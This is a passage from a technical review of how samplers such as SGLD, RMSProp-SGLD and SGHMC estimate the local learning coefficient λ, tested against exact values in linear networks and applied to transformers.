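Furman and Lau also tracked the estimate while linear networks were training. These networks had five inputs, five outputs and hidden layers of equal width, and their target was a diagonal matrix with entries 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. When the starting weights are small, gradient descent learns such a matrix roughly one direction at a time, and the loss falls in steps. The estimated λ rose as the loss fell. At each checkpoint, they replaced the target outputs with the network's own outputs to make the current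 weights an optimum.

However, the exact λ in this experiment is 5 · (5 + 5 − 5)/2 = 12.5 at every checkpoint. The starting weights are random and every hidden layer has at least five units, so the product of the matrices has rank 5 from the beginning, although its singular values start out tiny.

The number of directions that the sampler can detect increases during training. Each estimate used only 100 steps of size 10⁻⁶, over which the injected noise moves a weight by about 0.01. Such small moves barely change the product or the loss when all the weights are close to zero, but they change the loss much more once the network has learned a direction. The estimate therefore follows the effective rank of the network. This makes it useful for detecting changes during training, but it differs from λ as defined by the limit of small ε.

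### Networks with nonlinear units

For nonlinear networks of practical size, researchers can check the estimates only indirectly. Furman and Lau compared SGLD with MALA, which uses all the data at every step, on a ReLU network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units and ten outputs. The two samplers gave similar estimates for sample sizes from 100 to 100,000, and SGLD was much faster on the larger samples. This suggests that using batches adds little error, but the two methods could share other errors.

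They also multiplied the weights of one ReLU layer by a constant and divided those of the next layer by the same constant, which leaves the function and λ unchanged. The estimate stayed the same as the constant varied over eight orders of magnitude, but they had to adjust each layer's step size by hand to get this result. Furman and Lau conclude that accuracy on linear networks doesn't guarantee accuracy on nonlinear ones, and that a direct test will have to wait until mathematicians find additional exact values of λ.

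Researchers also use linear networks to calibrate samplers for other measurements. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses them to choose settings for a method that estimates how individual training examples affect a network. It keeps the settings that gave estimates of λ in good agreement with Aoyagi's formula.

Researchers apply the estimator to transformers, the networks behind current language models. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use it in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* to follow how parts of a model specialize during training, and Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) use it to study how far a model can be compressed.

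The settings for such models can differ greatly from those used in the linear tests. Van Wingerden, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *DevInterp*, a software library for these estimates, called the procedure "more of an art than a science". In the 2026 version of the library, Snell, Wind and colleagues still warn that all sampling is sensitive to its settings. In their example for a language model, they set nβ to 30, compared with about 72,000 in the largest linear networks. With this smaller nβ and the same γ, a direction needs about 2,400 times as much curvature to contribute as much to the estimate.

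## Samplers compared at optima of different degeneracy

Any gap between Furman and Lau's estimates and Aoyagi's formula could have come from the sampler or from a starting point whose local λ really was larger. Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this ambiguity in their benchmark (2025, revised 2026). They construct starting weights whose local λ they can calculate, then compare SGLD with four other samplers.

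### Optima with known local values

All layers have the same width d. Hitchcock and Hoogland first fill the weight matrices with zeros and ones, placing at most a single 1 in each row and column. They can read the rank pattern directly from these matrices.

The comparison uses two kinds of optimum. At a "special" point, every layer has the same matrix, with r ones on the diagonal and r drawn at random between 0 and d/2. Every product of consecutive matrices then has rank r, so Aoyagi's formula gives the local λ. At a "generic" point, each layer has its own random rank and shuffled rows and columns. The comparison excludes any draw in which the full product is zero.

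For example, in a network with two layers of width 4 and true rank 1, λ = 7 and m = 2 at the special point, where both matrices have rank 1. At a generic point where W_1 is invertible and W_2 has rank 1, λ = 8 and m = 1. Half the parameter count is 16.

Both kinds of point matter in practice. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours special points because the smallest weights that reproduce a rank-r matrix have rank r in every layer. Training from random weights without this penalty tends to leave the layers with higher ranks.

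The integer programs for the local λ at generic points become impractical to solve in larger networks, so Hitchcock and Hoogland test these points only in networks with two to five layers of width 5 to 50, which have at most about 10,000 weights. They test special points in networks with up to about 100 million weights. The rule used to compute the generic values is still a conjecture at some optima of networks with three or more layers, so a few of the reference values could be wrong.

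Weights of exactly zero and one would be an unrealistic starting point, so Hitchcock and Hoogland then apply a random change of basis to every layer, including the input and output. This changes the weights and the true matrix but not the rank pattern, λ or m. The random matrices have singular values between 0.61 and 1.65, and the changes of basis in the hidden layers cancel in the product, so every nonzero singular value of the product lies between 0.37 and 2.7 at any depth. This keeps the calculation stable but leaves out a difficulty of trained networks, which often have very weak but nonzero directions.

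### The five samplers

Two of the samplers are adaptive, meaning they give each weight its own step size. RMSProp-SGLD divides the step size by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so weights with small gradients take larger steps. Adam-SGLD does the same and also replaces the current gradient with a running average. Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) gives the weights momentum and slows them with fixed friction. The stochastic gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat (SGNHT) also uses momentum but adjusts the friction during the run.

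Hitchcock and Hoogland tested each sampler on 100 randomly drawn networks per size class, with a million examples, batches of 500, a pull of γ = 1 and a single run of 50,000 steps. They counted only the last 10% of the steps, and repeated the test for a range of step sizes because in practice nobody knows the right one beforehand.

They describe the outputs as noisy, but the noise must have been negligible. Their estimate subtracts the loss of a single batch at the starting weights. If the noise had variance σ² in each of the 30 outputs, that loss would vary by about 0.35σ² from batch to batch. The estimate multiplies the loss by nβ, which is about 72,000, so it would vary by about 25,000σ². Since λ is at most 450 in a network of width 30, this variation would be larger than λ itself unless σ² were very small.

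The comparison used three measures. The relative error is positive when the estimate is too low. The failure rate is the share of runs that end in numerical breakdown. The order preservation rate is the share of pairs of networks that the estimates rank correctly, which is often what researchers need when they follow one network through training.

### Results

At special points in large networks, every sampler is accurate on average at some step size. The two adaptive samplers are accurate on average over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates vary less. SGLD is accurate on average only at step sizes where a substantial share of its runs break down. The adaptive samplers' advantage is clear at 1 million and 10 million weights, smaller at 100 million, and uncertain at 100,000.

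The adaptive samplers also preserve the order of λ better in the larger models, often at step sizes too small for accurate values. However, this test is easy, because an estimator that responded only to width would put most pairs in the right order. At special points λ is between about 0.25 and 0.47 times the squared width, which varies by a factor of up to 16 in the 10-million class. Following a single network through training is a harder test because the width is fixed.

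Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp-SGLD to Adam-SGLD because its failures are easier to notice. When the step size is too large, RMSProp-SGLD's loss shows large spikes and its estimates jump to orders of magnitude above half the parameter count, which λ cannot exceed. Adam-SGLD gets worse gradually, with no obvious sign of trouble.

In the small networks, where they could test both kinds of optimum, the ranking is different:

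| Sampler | Special points | Generic points |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Too low | Accurate |
| RMSProp-SGLD | About right or slightly high | Too high |
| Adam-SGLD | About right or slightly high | Too high |
| SGHMC | Fairly accurate | Accurate |
| SGNHT | Fairly accurate | Accurate |

All five samplers give more scattered estimates at special points. SGHMC and SGNHT do best overall, but the adaptive samplers do better than them at special points in larger networks. Nobody knows whether the same happens at generic points, because the reference values can't be obtained there. For SGLD, a larger step size doesn't fix the underestimation at special points and mainly causes more runs to fail.

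For this comparison, Hitchcock and Hoogland gave each sampler the step size that brought its estimates closest to the known values of λ. The table therefore shows how the samplers perform when well tuned, but they can't be tuned this way on a network whose λ is unknown.

### How much multiplicity can lower an estimate

A sampler can also miss λ without making any mistake, because the estimate equals λ only in the limit of infinite data. Hitchcock and Hoogland don't work out this effect, but its approximate size follows from the volume formula. Write t for nβ. The average loss follows from the integral of e^(−tK) over the weights, as in the derivation of WBIC, but this time with the logarithmic factor (log t)^(m−1) included. The result is

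expected estimate ≈ λ − (m − 1)/log(nβ).

With a million examples, log(nβ) is 11.2. At a special point, m is a(L − a) + 1, where a is the remainder when the spare width d − r is divided by L. With at most five layers, m is therefore at most 7, and the estimate is too low by at most 0.54. The worst case in the benchmark's small class is five layers of width 5 with true rank 2, where λ is 11 and the estimate is 5% too low. In the larger classes, m can reach 401, but λ is then so large that the estimate is less than 0.4% too low.

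Multiplicity therefore can't be the main reason SGLD underestimates λ at special points. It would also affect all five samplers, and the adaptive ones don't underestimate λ.

The formula becomes unreliable when the correction is large. For 20 layers of width 10 and a true matrix of zero, where λ = 27.5 and m = 101, it predicts an estimate of 18.6, but the terms it leaves out could easily change that. For a chain of ten single units with a target of zero, where λ = 1/2 and m = 10, it predicts −0.30, which is impossible because K is never negative. If the weights are uniform between −1 and 1, the actual value is about 0.035, so the correction is too large, but the estimate is still far below λ.

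The size of the region that the sampler explores matters too. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, solves the case K = a²b², which is a linear network with widths 1, 1 and 1 and a target of zero. If the pull limits the weights to a radius of about h (so that γ = 1/h²), the expected estimate is close to

1/2 − 1/(log(16th⁴) − 0.58).

For t = 10,000 and h = 2, this is 0.43, while the simpler formula gives 0.39.

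Cai's result suggests a reason for SGLD's low estimates at special points. With the step size Furman and Lau used for small networks, 50,000 steps spread a weight along a flat direction by only about 0.16, much less than the radius of 1 the pull allows. Putting h = 0.16 into the formula gives 0.33, compared with 0.43 for h = 1. At a smooth optimum, the radius hardly matters once it is large enough to affect the loss. Samplers that take larger steps in flat directions, as the adaptive ones do, would be less affected by this problem. This argument is rough because a chain that is still spreading out doesn't follow the distribution the formula assumes.

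### Why the adaptive samplers may overestimate

Hitchcock and Hoogland report the overestimates at generic points but do not explain them. One possible cause is a missing drift correction. If the step size depends on the weights, the sampler needs this correction to keep the intended distribution, as *Sampling via Stochastic Interpolants by Langevin-based Velocity and Initialization Estimation* (2026) explains for this type of method. The benchmark's pseudocode omits it for both adaptive samplers.

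In one dimension, leaving out the correction makes the sampler draw points with probability proportional to the intended density divided by the step size. Steps are shorter where the gradient is steep, so the sampler spends too much time at high loss and the estimate is too high. If the step size responded instantly to the gradient, a quadratic direction would contribute 1 to the estimate instead of 1/2. The actual samplers average the squared gradient over time, which should make the effect much smaller. Restoring the correction in an experiment could test this explanation. The explanation would also have to account for the weaker bias at special points, where limited exploration may offset it.

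### Why convergence theorems don't apply

No existing theorem settles which of these samplers to trust. Proofs that SGLD converges usually assume that the gradient is Lipschitz, meaning that the gradients at two points differ by at most a constant times the distance between the points. Other proofs require an auxiliary function that has bounded second derivatives and is at least as large as a multiple of the squared gradient. Such a function grows at most quadratically, so the gradient again grows at most linearly.

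Linear networks with L ≥ 2 layers violate both conditions, because their loss has degree 2L and its gradient has degree 2L − 1. The highest-degree terms could cancel for particular data, but Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that this happens with probability zero if the inputs have a probability density.

Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a 2011 theorem by Hutzenthaler and colleagues, which implies that the basic Langevin scheme (SGLD without random batches) diverges whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly.

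A chain of L single units with a target of zero shows what goes wrong. If all the weights equal x, one step without noise multiplies each of them by

1 − nβε · x^(2L−2),

where ε is the step size. Once the subtracted term exceeds 2, the weights change sign and grow, so the next step overshoots even further. With nβ = 72,000 and ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸, the step size in Furman and Lau's largest tests, this happens when x is above 37 for two layers but already above 1.2 for 20 layers. The random noise will push any chain past the threshold eventually. For two layers this would take far longer than any experiment, so a run can give good local estimates even though the sampler has no long-run distribution at all. For deep networks the danger is real, which fits the failed runs in the benchmark.

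Researchers would need a theorem about the region that a chain explores in a limited time. Watanabe's proof that the estimator is unbiased for large samples assumes correct sampling from a bounded region, but the Gaussian pull only discourages large moves. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard what keeps the chains local as a central open problem.

Another option is to switch to a "tamed" sampler, which limits the step where the gradient is large. Falk (2026), in *Time-Inhomogeneous Preconditioned Langevin Dynamics*, proves convergence for one such method with adaptive steps. The proof requires the gradient to be only locally Lipschitz, which holds for the gradient of any polynomial. It is unclear whether linear networks meet the proof's other conditions, and the benchmark's five samplers don't include this method.

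### Newer tests on linear networks

Several papers from mid-2026 use the exact values to test estimates of λ or alternatives to such estimates. In *Dead-Direction Signatures*, Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026) ran SGLD on 14 two-layer networks with ten inputs, five outputs and hidden widths from 2 to 5. The estimates averaged 99% of the exact λ. The lowest was 61%, so the other 13 averaged about 102%. Shirodkar and Narayanan tuned the sampler's settings toward the known λ. In all 14 networks, the input layer is wide enough that m = 1, so the test doesn't cover ties between pieces of the optimal set.

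The same paper's second test, done without this help, uses three-layer networks with 20 inputs and 20 outputs, a true rank of 16 to 19 and various hidden widths. With hidden layers of 32 or more units, the exact λ is 200. Shirodkar and Narayanan chose the settings on one network by how consistent the estimates were, subject to the usual convergence checks, and reused them for the rest. This gave a pull of γ = 300. For hidden widths of 32, 64 and 128, the average estimates lie between 4.0 and 6.7, or about 2% to 3% of the exact value. They also rise by roughly 40% from width 32 to width 128, although λ doesn't change.

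Shirodkar and Narayanan attribute the gap to the difference between local and global λ. That difference can't explain it, because the global λ is the smallest of the local values, so a correct local estimate can't be below it. An overly strong pull is a better explanation, and it also makes repeated runs agree well. They recognize this problem when they discuss other settings with γ between 300 and 1,000.

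They mainly propose alternatives that need less compute than sampling and use the singular values of a layer's activations or the eigenvalues of a matrix built from its gradients. On the 14 two-layer networks, the rankings by these quantities agree closely with the ranking by λ, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 in absolute value. But the hidden width multiplied by the true rank has a correlation of 0.99, so they treat the agreement only as a basic check.

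Shirodkar (2026), in *Measuring Dead Directions*, tries to compute λ itself without sampling. The method moves away from the trained weights along one direction at a time and measures how quickly the network's predictions become sensitive to further changes. If the loss grows as the 2k-th power of the distance, the direction has a coefficient of 1/(2k). The method then adds the coefficients of independent directions and takes the smallest one where directions cross. For a target of zero, the results are:

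| Widths | Exact λ | Shirodkar's value | Half the parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of 2 to 5 weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 to 2.5 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3, 2, 3 | 2.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 4, 2, 4 | 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3.5 | 9 | 9 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 8 |

The method is exact for chains, where the optimal set consists of coordinate hyperplanes. In wider networks, the pieces of this set are not aligned with the weight coordinates, and the method returns half the parameter count for two layers and far too small a value for three layers. Shirodkar also lists correct values for these networks, but calculates them with Aoyagi's formula.

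Cai keeps the same sampler but changes the statistic, starting from Imai's variance method, which researchers can also use partway through training. When the losses are measured on random batches, their noise adds to the variance, which the method multiplies by (nβ)². Cai therefore evaluates several batches at each point the sampler visits, estimates the noise from the spread of their losses, and subtracts it.

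On K = a²b² with nβ = 10,000, the uncorrected variance method gives an estimate of 6.68, and Cai's corrected version gives 0.431, with a standard deviation of 0.096 over five runs. The correct value for this finite nβ and radius is 0.425, so comparing the corrected estimate with λ = 0.5 would have made an accurate result look like a 14% underestimate. The example has only two weights and uses exact gradients, so it tests the noise correction but not the sampler. The correction also matters in a small classifier of handwritten digits, where noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance after 40 passes through the data.

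### From linear networks to transformers

Hitchcock and Hoogland also used SGLD and RMSProp-SGLD to estimate λ for individual attention heads at different stages of training, in a transformer language model with four attention layers. RMSProp-SGLD gave similar curves over a wider range of step sizes, with fewer spikes in the loss, and failed visibly when the step size was too large. SGLD gave inconsistent curves, sometimes without any sign of failure.

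These properties are useful, but nobody knows the exact λ of an attention head, so the comparison can only assess stability, not accuracy. The estimates for Shirodkar and Narayanan's three-layer networks were stable but almost entirely wrong, and RMSProp-SGLD's overestimates at generic points could likewise go unnoticed in a transformer. Researchers already use such adaptive samplers elsewhere, for example to follow reinforcement learning in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026).

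Linear networks also don't fully test degeneracy in which a very flat loss brings λ below half the codimension. Flatness slows sampling. With nβ = 72,000, a sampler has to move about 0.004 from the minimum before nβ times the loss reaches 1 if the loss is x², but about 0.06 if it is x⁴. Random steps of the same size take roughly 270 times as long to cover the larger distance. Special points test this partly, because the loss there has directions without curvature, but good results on them don't guarantee good results on flatter models.

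*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* gives an algorithm that finds the exact λ for any polynomial in two variables, in a number of steps that grows at most with the square of the degree. If researchers fix all but two weights of a transformer and the remaining loss is equivalent to a polynomial, they could check a sampler's estimate against this exact value. This would test the sampler on a real nonlinear model, but not on sampling millions of weights at once.
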